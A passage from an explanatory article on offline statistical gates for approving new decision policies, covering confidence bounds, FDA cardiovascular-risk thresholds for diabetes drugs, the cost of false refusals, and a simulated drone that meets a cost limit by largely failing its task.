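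The allowance for chance also grows with the number of comparisons. Six starting rules and 60 rounds of search allow up to 125 comparisons, which makes a Hoeffding allowance about 50% wider than for a single comparison at a 5% error rate. But counting comparisons isn't enough if the language model writes each new rule after seeing how earlier ones did on the same demand data. Huang and colleagues therefore assume the bounds stay valid during this search, and show that they do under certain conditions on how the replay data are sampled.

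The mismatch margin makes explicit an assumption that most gates leave out. The shop can estimate the margin from how much demand has changed before, but future changes could be larger. If the margin is too small, the gate can approve a rule that loses money.

The system's rules cost less than the best of five standard rules 83% of the time in 30 simulated test problems and 67% of the time on real retail data. These experiments show that the system is useful, but they don't test the formal guarantee because they used practical adjustments to the mismatch margin and to the allowance for small samples.

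### Use in real decisions

None of these studies reports a live release that went ahead because an offline bound met its limit. Thomas and colleagues used data from a Fortune 20 company but measured the resulting advertising policies in simulation. Haroon and Fleming worked with simulated robots, and Huang and colleagues tested their ordering rules on past retail data. Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied their method to medical records, but that test was retrospective too. Companies may use similar gates without publishing the results.

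Drug regulators have used the same kind of rule with clinical trial data. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on the heart risks of new type 2 diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio relative to a control group was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

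The patients in those trials had taken the new drug, so the bound didn't depend on importance weights or a model of untried treatments. The two limits also made the decision gradual, because a drug could reach patients with moderate evidence but the company then had to collect more.

### Whether the gates are worth using

The main argument for a gate is that it makes the standard of evidence explicit before anyone has a result to defend. A team that has spent a year on a new policy will find reasons to trust a promising estimate. With a fixed limit and a single test, the team's enthusiasm can't raise the chance of wrongly approving the policy. A gate that works from old records can also reject a policy before it harms anyone, and the hospital then keeps its current rule, whose effects it already knows.

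But refusing to deploy a new rule can also harm patients. Suppose the old rule harms 4% of patients and the new one would harm 2%. In a hospital with 2,000 patients a year, each year of delay means about 40 extra patients harmed. A hospital relying on the 1,000-patient trial described earlier would refuse this improvement 44% of the time.

The hospital can reduce false refusals by accepting more false gos. At an error rate of 20% instead of 5%, the drug passes with up to 24 reactions, and the chance of approving the better rule rises from 56% to about 85%. This may be reasonable if doctors would notice a problem quickly and could return to the old rule. It would be reckless if the harm were permanent or slow to appear. The usual 5% doesn't depend on whether doctors could catch and reverse the harm. Abdelwahed and colleagues similarly suggest that the right time to switch depends on the cost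 of collecting more data and how much risk the user will accept.

A team can also avoid a flat refusal by submitting something less ambitious to the gate. Conformal policy control does this by mixing the new policy with the old one until the estimated risk is within the limit. Steier recommends that teams with poor data coverage report an interval for a policy's performance instead of trying to improve the policy.

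Gates can also be too narrow, because a system can meet a harm limit and still be a bad choice. In one of Haroon and Fleming's additional tests, a simulated drone had to fly fast without exceeding its cost budget. Their method reduced its average cost from 36.5 to zero, but its reward fell from 383 to 42. The policy met the safety limit largely by failing at the task. The method could not detect this, and one of the five runs received a certificate. A hospital could likewise approve a dosing rule that avoids severe reactions by giving too little of the drug to work, unless its test also requires a minimum recovery rate.
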